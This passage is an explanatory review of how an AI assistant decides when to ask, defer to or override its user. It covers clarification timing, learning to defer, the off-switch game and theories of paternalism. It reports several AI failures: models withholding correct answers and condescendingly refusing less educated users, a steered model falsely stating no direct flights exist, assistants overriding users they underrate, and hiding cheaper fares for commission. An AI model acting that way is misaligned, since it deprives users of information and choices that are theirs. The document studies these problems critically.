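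Scores for question value also ignore questions that the agent should have asked but didn't. In the shopping tasks, each user had an average of 7.1 unstated requirements. Even uncapped agents discovered only 31.1% of them, so asking too little was the bigger problem there. The agents that checked their questions against a record missed slightly more, because they sometimes mistook an option on a product page for something the user wanted. An assistant could make the same mistake by assuming that a user would pay for a direct flight because one exists.

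The benefit of such checking also depends on how much users volunteer. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, checking raised the score by 11.7 points when simulated users disclosed only what the agent asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed their original instructions. The researchers don't know which behavior is closer to that of real users.

### When in a task a question still helps

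An answer loses value as the assistant completes work that depends on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit. If *C*(*t*) is the share of the work up to time *t* that depended on the missing information and can't be undone, then:

value of an answer at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

If 60% of the work depended on a wrong assumption, at most 40% of the answer's original value remains.

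To measure the decline, the researchers removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at set points while the agent worked. The missing information might be the goal, such as what kind of report to write, or an input, such as which file to use. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that involve using online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set that involves repairing code.

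| Point at which the agent got the information | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Input, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal was very useful at the start and nearly useless by halfway, while information about inputs lost its value more slowly. Gulati and colleagues conclude that a clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their code-repair results contradict this, since even information that arrived 90% of the way through raised the success rate. Each figure is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

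Late answers also wasted more work. On a third set of tasks, set in a simulated company, the share of earlier steps that were wasted rose from zero when the information came early to 21.7% when it came near the end. A step counted as wasted if a fully informed agent would not have taken it. When the models could choose when to ask on those tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three are older models, and current ones may time their questions better.

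When an assistant books a flight, the best time to ask the user a question depends on the question. The assistant should confirm the destination before it searches. Asking about price and speed that early may waste the user's time, because one flight could be both the cheapest and the fastest. After the search, the assistant knows that the choice is between saving $120 and saving three hours. The user's answer is equally useful at any point before the assistant pays, but changing the flight afterward may involve a fee.

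### Whether silence spares the user

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model avoids asking questions out of consideration for a busy user. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 tasks from MCP-Atlas with necessary details missing and varied how the prompt described the user. When the model could not ask questions, it passed 39.3% of the tasks' checkpoints.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Checkpoints passed |
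|---|---|---|
| A supervisor, waiting to answer | 266 | 64.9% |
| Working on something else but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| None | 186 | 62.6% |
| A busy executive | 124 | 56.0% |

The busy executive was asked about half a question less per task than the supervisor and got a result 8.9 points worse. Pu and colleagues did not price the user's time, but their figures allow a rough calculation. If a task is worth $50 and the score reflects how much of that value the user receives, the executive lost $4.45 per task to avoid 0.47 of a question, or about $9.40 for each question avoided. A one-minute question would cost that much only to someone who valued an hour at more than $560, or who lost far more than a minute of work when interrupted. If the task were worth $5, avoiding a question would cost 94 cents, and a user who values an hour at $60 would be better off not being asked.

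The prompt that described the user as busy also told the model to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the word "busy". The model asked more when the missing information was essential, whoever the user was, so it could to some extent identify which questions mattered.

The rule also can't help with a gap the assistant doesn't notice. Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases such as "the file" could cause agents more trouble than leaving the detail out, because agents often confidently guessed wrong. A user who requests "a reasonable flight" may similarly get a booking without being asked anything, even though "reasonable" doesn't settle the question about the $120.

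An assistant can still ask too often, even when each answer is worth more than the time it takes. If a user's time is worth $60 an hour and an assistant asks 30 one-minute questions a day, each with an answer worth $1.10, the user spends half an hour answering and ends up only $3 better off. If the user also needs a minute to get back to work after each question, they lose $27 a day. Most formulas leave this out because they assign the same cost to the thirtieth question as to the first. Users may lose patience even sooner. In Kapoor and Horvitz's survey, 24 of the 36 participants who answered wanted the questions confined to a short training period.

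An assistant can take up less of the user's time by reusing answers. An answer worth 30 cents for a single taxi choice doesn't justify a minute of the user's time, but if it settles 100 such choices, it is worth $30 and still takes only a minute. Kapoor and Horvitz's program made this kind of calculation by counting how much an answer would improve its later predictions. Reuse saves less if the value the user places on their time changes from one situation to the next, since an old answer may then lead to the wrong taxi.

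### Who sets the cost of a question

Every system that applies the rule needs a figure for the cost of attention, which a designer usually supplies. Kapoor and Horvitz set it at $2 when a person was busy and $1 when they were not, for everyone in the two groups whose programs weighed costs. *Value of Information* uses the same cost for every question in a given test. It describes this as a simplification and notes that the rule would work equally well with a better model of the cost.

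An assistant that values every user's time at the same rate will ask some users too few questions and others too many. Suppose a designer sets the rate at $40 an hour, which prices a one-minute question at 67 cents. When an answer is worth 50 cents, the assistant won't ask, though a user who values an hour at $20 would gladly have spent a minute, worth 33 cents to them, to have a say. When an answer is worth 80 cents, the assistant will interrupt a user who values an hour at $60, for whom that minute is worth $1. The designer has then decided how much say each user gets, and neither can tell this from the booking.

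Letting users change the figure, as LookOut did, would help those who bother to. Using different figures at different times would also help, since the same person may welcome a question while waiting for a train and resent it during a meeting.

A cap on the number of questions is easier for a user to understand than a penalty for each question. Zhang and colleagues found that a cap also works better than telling a model to ask sparingly, which reduced demands on users' attention by only 16%. But a cap treats all questions as equally important. An assistant limited to one question might ask whether the user wants an aisle seat, and then have to guess whether three hours are worth $120 to them.

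## How a rating of the user's skill decides who decides

An assistant may also skip asking the user a question because it predicts a bad answer. It then relies on an estimate of the user's judgement and a rule for acting on it. Computer scientists first developed these rules for systems that share decisions with experts such as doctors and judges, but the same arithmetic applies to an assistant and its user.

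### Giving each case to whoever is more likely to be right

A system that screens patients for skin cancer can pass some cases to a doctor. In an older approach, called rejection learning, it does so when its own confidence is too low, however good or bad the doctor is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed that the system should also learn where the doctor tends to go wrong, and called this learning to defer. In their example, a system is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but it should still make the diagnosis if the doctor is even worse at it. The system should also pass on cases it would otherwise have kept when the doctor knows the illness well.

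Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the exact rule for when all mistakes are equally bad. The system defers when:

probability that the system's best answer is right ≤ probability that the person is right

Suppose an assistant has to predict whether its user will miss a connection, and its best answer has an 80% chance of being right. It should defer to a user who changes planes at that airport every week and is right 90% of the time, but not to a first-time visitor who is right 65% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag note that the rule can include a penalty for consulting the person. If that penalty equals a 15-point loss of accuracy, the assistant should not consult even the weekly traveler.

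Both probabilities are about the specific case, so an overall rating of the user is not enough. Suppose it snows on half of all travel days.

| Accuracy | Clear days | Snowy days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| User | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Assistant on clear days, user on snowy days | 95% | 75% | 85% |

An assistant that compared only the averages would never defer, and would be wrong more often than one that deferred when it snowed.

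A system has to estimate the person's accuracy from past decisions. Madras and colleagues suggest that it could use many people's decisions in place of one person's, since people tend to make similar mistakes. But this would give each user a group's rating, and Horvitz and Apacible's models of when people are busy worked badly for anyone but the person whose data they were built from. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) later extended the approach to experts who vary over time, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extended it to advice for the expert.

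### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that aims to benefit a person should let that person stop it. In the paper's model, a robot is unsure what a possible action would be worth to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

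If the person always judges correctly, waiting for their response is never worse than acting immediately, because the person will allow good actions and stop bad ones. Waiting is better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. The gain from waiting is the value of the information in the person's response.

An assistant faces a similar choice when a storm threatens its user's connection and it can move them to a safer flight for $60. If the user would otherwise have missed the connection, the move saves them a seven-hour wait. They value those hours at $20 each, or $140, so the move leaves them $80 better off. If they would have made the connection anyway, they lose the $60. The assistant thinks that, without the move, the user is equally likely to make or miss the connection.

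- Moving the user without asking is worth ½ × 80 − ½ × 60 = $10 on average.
- Doing nothing is worth $0.
- Deferring to a user who always judges correctly is worth ½ × 80 = $40.

Now suppose the user sometimes refuses a good move or accepts a bad one, and let *e* be the probability of either mistake. Deferring is then worth:

½ × (1 − *e*) × 80 − ½ × *e* × 60 = 40 − 70*e*

This is less than the $10 from acting when *e* is above 3/7, or about 43%. An assistant that estimates a higher error rate will override the user, even though its only aim is to benefit the user.

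Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that it is sometimes right for a machine to override a person. In their example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. They add that this is because the child's ability to reason is limited, so the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

Overconfidence about the action has the same effect as a low opinion of the user. If the assistant were 95% sure that the user would miss the connection, acting would seem to be worth $73 and deferring $(76 − 79*e*), where *e* is the user's error rate, so it would override anyone with an error rate above about 4%. If it were certain, it would defer only to someone who never made mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a machine will defer to an imperfect human only if it is uncertain.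 But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine with too little confidence is of little use, since it can't tell which actions are worth proposing.

### How underrating a user leads to an override

Suppose the user in the storm really errs 20% of the time, so deferring to them is worth $26. The table shows what happens when the assistant's estimate is wrong.

| Estimated error rate | Estimated value of deferring | Assistant's choice | Actual average result |
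|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $33 | Defers | $26 |
| 20% | $26 | Defers | $26 |
| 40% | $12 | Defers | $26 |
| 50% | $5 | Overrides | $10 |

If the assistant estimates the user's error rate at 40%, twice the true rate, it still defers to the user, so the mistake does no harm. If it estimates 50%, it acts without deferring, and the user is $16 worse off on average. Overrating the user's skill costs less in this example. When the user's answers are no better than a coin toss, deferring is worth $5 and acting is worth $10.

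Underrating the user is also harder to correct than overrating them. The assistant can test the user's judgement only by deferring and comparing the user's choice with what happens to the flight. If it overrides the user instead, a low rating can last indefinitely. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the researcher Ryan Carey raised a related objection to this approach. He argued that a machine starting with a wrong estimate of a person's rationality may resist correction within the framework that should make it defer.

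An error rate from one kind of decision may not apply to another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If an action is worth *U* dollars to the person, the probability that they allow it is:

P(allow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*))

A person with a higher *β* makes more errors. With *β* at 50, the user would wrongly refuse the $80 gain 17% of the time and wrongly accept the $60 loss 23% of the time. If the amounts were $8 and $6, they would err 46% and 47% of the time. An assistant that had watched only their small purchases would therefore judge their choices to be little better than random, and override them when the stakes were ten times higher.

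Asking for confirmation is a middle way. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a robot that allows for human mistakes by asking a person to confirm a command, and starts over if they don't. Suppose the assistant asks the user in the storm the same question twice, and starts again with a new pair of questions if the answers differ. If the user's 20% error rate comes from independent slips, the final answer is wrong about 6% of the time, which raises the value of deferring from $26 to about $36. Repeating the question doesn't help if the user has misunderstood the forecast, since they would make the same mistake each time.

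### Skill about facts and authority over values

In the storm example, an assistant with data on thousands of flights may well predict better than the user whether they will miss the connection, which is a question of fact. But how bad a seven-hour wait would be is a question of value, and the answer depends on what the user cares about.

A wrong assumption about values can make the assistant override a user whose skill it has rated correctly. The 43% threshold is the $60 fee divided by the $140 cost of a missed connection. If the assistant assumed the user valued an hour at $60 instead of $20, it would estimate that cost at $420, and the threshold would fall to 14%. It would then override the user whose error rate is 20%.

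Values can also distort the skill rating itself. Both versions of learning to defer score the system and the person against a set of right answers. A biopsy can provide the right answer for a doctor's judgment about a tumor, but no test can show whether a patient was right to refuse an operation that would have taken away their voice. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) states, "Many human choices cannot be objectively evaluated." Madras and colleagues write that a model should serve the objectives of the wider system, which often include accuracy and fairness, but somebody has to choose those objectives.

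Suppose a developer scores users on whether they pick the "best" flight, and works out the best flight by valuing every hour at $60. A user who values an hour at $20 has made ten bookings, five of which had a breakeven valuation between $20 and $60. The user chose correctly by their own values all ten times, which meant taking the slower flight in those five bookings. The developer counts those five choices as errors, so the user's recorded error rate is 50%, high enough for the assistant to override them in the storm.

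An assistant can avoid this by splitting the decision with the user. It could tell them, "You have about a 50% chance of missing your connection and waiting seven hours. Would you pay $60 to avoid that risk?" Paying is worthwhile if avoiding the wait is worth more than $120 to the user. They can answer without knowing anything about storms, and the assistant doesn't have to guess how they would feel about the wait.

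The division isn't exact, because people can also misjudge what an experience will be like for them. A user may have forgotten how miserable their last long layover was. If the assistant has a record of their complaints, it can remind them before they answer. They then have better information and still weigh it themselves.

### How models judge a user's expertise

An AI assistant may respond to signs of a user's background even without an explicit skill rating. Researchers look for such responses with probes, simple classifiers that they train to read information from a language model's internal activity. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) probed a Llama 2 chat model, now far out of date. On conversations that language models wrote while playing different users, the best probes identified education level with 96% accuracy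 and socioeconomic status with 97%.

The researchers then altered these internal signals to see whether the answers changed. When they asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the signal for the user's socioeconomic status to low, it stated that no direct flights were available. A user who received this answer would lose the chance to pay for a direct flight, however much they valued their time.

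Later work suggests that newer models also represent their users. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), probes identified users' demographic groups with 100% accuracy in every model tested. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a successful probe doesn't show that the information affects the answer. The paper identifies an internal signal that tends to be stronger when cues about the user shift a model's recommendations further, and uses that signal to suppress the shift.

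Other researchers build skill ratings deliberately. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) estimates a user's expertise separately for each query, which suits the case-by-case rule for deferring. *ExPerT* (2026) also draws on how the user types. Both systems' estimates need to be compared with users' actual skill, but *ExPerT* uses self-ratings for this, which may partly measure confidence. *RecQuest* (2025) compares self-ratings with scores on a knowledge quiz. A quiz is more objective, but someone who knows little about aviation may still judge their own connecting flight well.

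One version of the *RecQuest* estimator updates its rating of the user's skill after each message but never lowers it. Its designers chose this for stability. As a result, one clumsy question can't lower a user's rating, but one lucky remark could raise it permanently. For the user in the storm, a rating that is too high would do less harm than one that is too low.

### Worse answers for some users

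Signs of low education or poor English can also lower the quality of a model's help. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions accompanied by a short biography of the user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three were less accurate for users with less education and for non-native English speakers. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. In one refusal, it wrote that the terminology "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village."

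The models could answer the same questions correctly for other users, so they were withholding information they had. All three models are now old, and a language model wrote most of the biographies, which may have been caricatures that exaggerated the effect.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found a milder effect of fluency in *Lost in Translation*. They had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. A one-point rise in one aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality on a five-point scale. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of about 0.21 points. The models seldom copied spelling or grammar mistakes but did copy weak organization and limited vocabulary.

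These results don't show that the models rated less fluent users as less able. A vague request gives a model less to work with, and the content of the request, including how fully the user developed the ideas in it, was one of the aspects that mattered most. Poole-Dayan and colleagues kept the question the same and changed only the biography, so their study is better evidence that models respond to the person, though it tested older models.

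### When a model expects too much of people

Models can also overrate people's judgement. Liu, Geng and colleagues (*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, 2025) asked several now-outdated models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices.

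This error would make an assistant more willing to defer, but it could also mislead it about what the user wants. Suppose a user books a connecting flight because they overlooked a direct one that cost $15 more and saved three hours. An assistant that assumes the choice was rational will conclude that the user values an hour at $5 or less. In a second experiment, GPT-4o's inferences about people's preferences closely matched those people make about each other, so a human travel agent might make the same mistake.

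Newer models show a similar problem when they simulate users. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), two Gemini models playing school pupils scored almost perfectly on reading tasks that real pupils find hard, and the more capable model was less realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. A developer who tested an assistant only on simulated beginners could therefore overestimate how well real beginners would understand it and miss their objections to being overruled.

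### Adapting the help to the user's skill

Despite these risks, an assistant that ignored skill would serve many users badly. *Who's Asking?* (2025), a test of how models answer different kinds of user, gives an answer credit if its complexity suits the user's knowledge. A first-time flyer may need to hear that an airline doesn't have to rebook them if they miss a connection on a separate ticket, while a frequent flyer probably already knows this.

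The value-of-information rule supports treating beginners and frequent flyers differently. Suppose a user with separate tickets has a 5% chance of missing the second flight and having to buy a new ticket for $400. A warning would let them avoid this expected loss of $20. Reading it takes a minute, which is worth $1 to a user whose time is worth $60 an hour. If 60% of beginners don't know they would have to buy a new ticket, the warning is worth $12 to the average beginner. If only 1% of frequent flyers don't know, it is worth an average of 20 cents to them, less than the $1 of time it takes to read.

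A wrong rating does limited harm here. If the assistant mistakes a frequent flyer for a beginner, the flyer loses a minute but still chooses the flight. If the assistant chose for them, the same mistake could cost them $16, as in the storm example, and some people would also take it as an insult to their competence.

Low skill can also be a reason to rephrase a question. The models in Deng and colleagues' tests asked users with little coding knowledge the fewest questions. If such a user can't usefully be asked which database to install, an assistant could still ask whether several people need to edit the records at once. The user knows the answer, and the assistant can work out the technical consequences.

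### What happens to skill when the assistant decides

An assistant's decisions can change the skill it is trying to estimate. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) reviews evidence that people who rely on decision-support systems lose some of their own competence. As financial professionals relied more on AI, they reported knowing less about their customers' data and about how to do tasks unaided. Auditors who had mainly worked with support systems did worse on audit tasks than others with similar experience. In another study, students gave better feedback on each other's work with an AI tool, but their comments became shorter and more generic once the tool was removed.

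This evidence is limited because the financial professionals were describing themselves and the student study followed people only briefly. Buijsman and colleagues also accept that losing a skill can be harmless, as when a programmer writes less code unaided but produces better software with an assistant. Many travelers would happily forget how to compare fares. The loss matters more if they sometimes have to rebook without the assistant, or if they need the skill to notice its mistakes.

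The rules for deferring don't account for this loss, because they treat the person's error rate as fixed. Suppose a user errs 35% of the time, but the assistant estimates 45% and so overrides them. After a year without practice, the user's error rate may rise to 45%. The assistant's records would then support its original estimate, even though the estimate became accurate only because the assistant kept overriding the user.

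Letting a beginner decide can benefit them in the long run. Suppose a user's answers about storms start out no better than chance, so each decision they make costs them $5 compared with leaving it to the assistant. If ten decisions reduce their error rate to 20%, the practice has cost $50, but each later decision is worth $16 more than if the assistant had acted alone. The user recovers the cost after four more storms. Someone who flies once a year might reasonably decline the practice, so whether to build the skill also depends on the user's values.

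Buijsman and colleagues distinguish competence from a second part of autonomy, the ability to form values that are genuinely one's own. They describe an experiment in which people wrote about social media with the help of a model that was biased for or against it. Their own opinions shifted towards the model's. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it didn't. If an assistant shifted a user's preference for faster flights in this way, the user's choices would then confirm the assistant's estimate of their hourly rate.

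To protect skills, Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people work of their own instead of having them check a machine's output. In one study they cite, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft. In a breast-cancer screening trial, by contrast, a radiologist and an AI system examined the scans independently, and together they found more cancers than the usual two radiologists. A travel assistant could let a user who wants to stay in practice pick a flight before it shows its own choice. This takes more of the user's time, but it lets the assistant see how well they choose without its influence.

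## When choosing for a user is paternalistic

An assistant that misjudges what an hour is worth to its user may book the wrong flight and cost them $60. Another might overrule its user for their own good and leave them $60 better off. Many people would call only the second assistant paternalistic, even though it did less harm, so paternalism must depend on more than what the user loses. Philosophers disagree about what else it depends on, and some ordinary bookings are paternalistic under one definition but not another.

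### Three definitions

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin says an act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, the person hasn't consented, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will promote that person's welfare, interests, values or good. He calls the first condition the trickiest. Lying clearly meets it, and so does withholding information that someone has a right to. A less clear case is a father who leaves a child's share of an inheritance to a sibling to manage because the child is bad with money. The child had no legal claim to the share, so the father may not have interfered with the child's liberty or autonomy.

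Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, gives another case that is hard to describe as a loss of liberty. Angus is trying to quit smoking, and his brother Malcolm doubts that Angus will last the first week. Every morning Malcolm buys every carton of Angus's favorite brand in the local shops. Malcolm violates no right, and he may even add to Angus's freedom by helping him quit. But he treats Angus like a child, because he puts the cigarettes out of reach instead of talking to him.

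Seana Shiffrin's definition covers Malcolm because it depends on motives rather than effects. On her account, behavior is paternalistic when it aims to affect a person or something they are entitled to control, and substitutes the actor's judgement or action for theirs on their interests or other matters that are theirs to decide. The actor must also be acting on the belief that their own judgement or agency is in some respect better.

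Jonathan Quong defines paternalism as trying to improve another person's welfare, interests or values in a decision they face, because of a negative judgement about their ability to decide well. This judgement is about how well they would decide if they had the relevant information. An assistant that tells a user about a fare they overlooked is therefore not being paternalistic, since doing so implies nothing about how well they would use the information.

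Shiffrin's definition is broader because it doesn't require the paternalist to aim at the other person's good. Suppose an assistant books the direct flight for a user who wanted to save $120, because it calculates that the user's children would benefit from having their parent home sooner. If the aim is only to benefit the children, Dworkin and Quong would not count this as paternalism. Shiffrin could, since the trip is the user's to plan and the assistant has put its own judgement first. Fox thinks Shiffrin's definition is too broad, because it also covers social workers who take children away from a struggling household, which may insult the parents but is done for the children.

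All three definitions refer to what someone believes or intends, and it is unclear whether software does either. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, compares paternalism to cruelty. We explain cruelty by referring to people who knowingly cause distress, but someone can also be cruel by accident or through ignorance. Similarly, an assistant might unknowingly act paternalistically if it overrides a user because of a low estimate of their judgement. A developer could test for this by raising the estimate and seeing whether the assistant then leaves the choice to the user. Fox's own definition is harder for software to meet because it requires the paternalist to act out of care for the person. An assistant that cares about nobody could not be paternalistic in this sense, though its designers could.

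### Four versions of the flight booking

In the flight example, the direct flight costs $120 more and suits a user who values an hour at more than $40.

In the first version, the user tells the assistant to pick whichever flight it thinks suits them. The assistant guesses from their past trips that an hour is worth $60 to them and books the direct flight. An hour is actually worth $20 to them, so they lose $60. This is not paternalistic under any of the three definitions, because the user consented and the assistant chose because they asked it to, regardless of what it thought of their judgement. Cholbi likewise holds that consent to someone else's involvement in a decision removes the paternalism. The assistant made a mistake that better data would correct.

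In the second version, the user gives only a date and a destination, and the assistant applies the official U.S. value for personal air travel, $36.10 an hour. It books the connection, and a user who values an hour at $60 is $60 worse off. This too is normally a mistake rather than paternalism. The assistant can use an average without judging how well this user would choose, and it has some discretion because the user didn't say how much their time is worth.

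Whether the choice is paternalistic may depend on why the assistant didn't ask. Suppose it could easily have asked, but didn't because it rated the user's skill as low and predicted a bad answer. The booking and the loss are the same, but the assistant has now used the average because it doesn't trust the user to supply a better figure. That fits Quong's and Shiffrin's definitions of paternalism. Dworkin's is harder to apply because it depends on what the user's silence permitted. Silence plausibly permits an assistant to use an average when it can't easily ask, but is a weaker justification when the assistant could ask and doesn't trust the user to answer well.

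In the third version, the assistant reads the user's calendar, sees a run of late nights, and books the direct flight because it thinks the user should rest more. The user didn't ask it to look after their sleep, but it spent $120 of their money doing so. This is paternalistic under all three definitions, even if the user values an hour at $60 and the time saved is worth more to them than the $120.

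In the fourth version, the assistant shows the user only the direct flight. If it hides the cheaper one to make the user rest, it withholds information the user would expect to have, which is one of Dworkin's clear cases of interference. According to Cholbi, an omission can be as paternalistic as an act because in both cases someone predicts what another person would otherwise choose and arranges for them to choose something else. But if the assistant hides the cheaper flight because its maker earns a commission on the direct one, the aim is the maker's profit, so the right complaint is disloyalty or deception.

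| What the assistant does | Dworkin | Shiffrin | Quong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the rate after the user delegates the choice | No | No | No |
| Uses an average because it lacks information | No | No | No |
| Uses an average because it expects a bad answer | Depends on what silence permits | Yes | Yes |
| Books the direct flight so that the user rests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hides the cheaper flight so that the user rests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
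| Hides the cheaper flight to earn a commission | No | No | No |

A user who sees only the final booking usually can't tell which row applies to them. They would need to know the reason for the choice as well as the rate.

### How wrong it is

A booking that an assistant makes for a user can be paternalistic and still be justified. In *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, Quong told Marshall that treating competent adults paternalistically is presumptively wrong because it conflicts with their status as free and equal persons. Strong enough reasons can defeat this presumption, and it doesn't apply to young children or people with very serious mental disabilities.

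Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, denies that a negative judgement of someone conflicts with their equal moral status. People with equal moral status can differ in ability, and everyone makes errors about what is good for them. If a user has missed four of their last five tight connections, an assistant that expects them to miss the next one has not treated them as a lesser person. Turner accepts that paternalism can lower someone's standing in others' eyes and is sometimes accompanied by real contempt, but he does not think a well-founded belief about a person's choices is insulting in itself. This defense depends on the evidence for the belief, and a user's grammar is very weak evidence of incompetence.

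Turner also argues that general rules can be more respectful than individual ones because they don't single anyone out. By this reasoning, applying $36.10 to everyone may be less insulting than giving one user a lower figure because of how they write, even if the lower figure is closer to their own. But Turner was writing about governments, which keep their distance from citizens. An assistant that reads its user's calendar is in a position more like a friend's, where Turner thinks paternalism fits less well.

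Fox sees paternalism as one of many ways to show too little respect for a person's agency, with no distinct insult of its own. It is milder than most because the paternalist means well, which partly excuses them. An assistant that hides a fare to earn a commission doesn't have that excuse.

Cholbi argues that whether paternalism is justified doesn't depend only on the size of the benefit, because some ways of interfering with a person's will are worse than others. Someone who wants a friend to be more frugal might ask them not to bring a birthday present, or might secretly disable the shopping ads on the friend's computer. Disabling the ads is more objectionable, even if both save the friend the same amount. Similarly, telling a user that they look tired and asking whether they would like the direct flight is milder than hiding the connecting flight, even if the user takes the direct flight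 either way.

### Correcting means and replacing ends

Defenders of paternalism often limit it to helping people achieve what they already want. Dworkin uses the term "weak paternalism" for the view that only this kind of interference is legitimate. If someone cares more about safety than convenience, a weak paternalist would allow a law that makes them wear a seatbelt. A strong paternalist would also make a motorcyclist wear a helmet, even if the rider truly cared more about the wind in their hair than about safety. *Future Imperfect* similarly distinguishes means-related paternalism from ends-related paternalism, in which a government agency thinks people have misjudged their own ends.

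Suppose a user asks for the cheapest way to reach a town and picks a connecting flight that lands after the last train, so they will need a $150 taxi instead of a $10 train ticket. The direct flight costs $120 more but arrives in time for the train, which makes the whole trip $20 cheaper. An assistant that switched them to the direct flight would be correcting their means of reaching their own goal, whereas the assistant that favored more rest for its user was replacing the user's goal.

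An hourly rate is hard to classify as a matter of means or ends. It expresses how much weight a person gives to having money and having time, which are both ends, so disagreeing with the rate usually means disagreeing about ends. But a user may also turn down the direct flight because of a mistake about means, such as misreading the length of the layover. The assistant would have to find that out before it could claim to be correcting a mistake.

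Dworkin also separates soft paternalism from hard paternalism, using a case from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. A man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks another language. A soft paternalist would stop him long enough to learn whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows. An assistant can follow the soft approach by waiting to book a flight until the user confirms that they know it involves changing airports. It should then book the flight.

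### Nudges and choice engines

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler proposed a form of paternalism that relies on nudges and takes no options away. A cafeteria might put fruit at eye level, or an employer might enroll staff in a pension plan that they can leave. Thaler and Sunstein say the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves," so a nudge should serve goals the person already has. An assistant would be nudging the user if it listed the direct flight first and the connecting flight just below it, but not if it booked the direct flight without showing the options, because the user would have no chance to choose the connecting one.

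Nudges that treat everyone alike can do harm even when they work. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, reviews evidence that graphic warning labels on sugary drinks have less effect on people with self-control problems than on people without them, who need less help. In one large sample, people were willing to pay an average of about $1 to avoid seeing the labels. Some people would also pay not to receive reports on their home energy use, although the reports save households money on average.

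The same can happen with flights. Suppose 100 travelers are about to book the connection out of habit, and half value an hour at $60 and half at $20. Listing the direct flight first gets 10 travelers from the first group and 20 from the second to switch to it. The first 10 gain $60 each and the other 20 lose $60 each, so the nudge leaves the travelers $600 worse off in total, although 30 of them arrive three hours sooner. If only the first 10 had switched, the total would have been a $600 gain.

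Sunstein's answer is personalization through what he calls choice engines. A choice engine takes information about a person and their preferences and returns one or more recommendations. Someone might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours on a charge. Sunstein mainly hopes these tools will fill gaps in people's knowledge and correct biases in their judgement, such as present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to the future. A buyer might reject a car that costs $800 more but saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years. An engine could point out the saving to that buyer without bothering people who had already considered it.

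A choice engine that only lists suitable options may not be paternalistic at all. A moderately paternalistic one might show an "are you sure?" prompt or require extra clicks before someone can pick a high-fee pension plan, and a highly paternalistic one would block that plan. Sunstein wants people to keep a high degree of freedom of choice because they care about different things. He also warns that choice engines could have biases of their own, and that self-interested companies could use the engines to exploit people.

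Recommending flights would be harder for a choice engine than recommending cars. Fuel savings are money, and most people can agree that $8,000 is more than $800 even if it comes later. But three hours of a stranger's time have no agreed price, so an engine that labels the direct flight "best for you" has to estimate how much an hour is worth to that user. A user who rejects the recommendation may value their time differently.

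### Whether there is a true preference to recover

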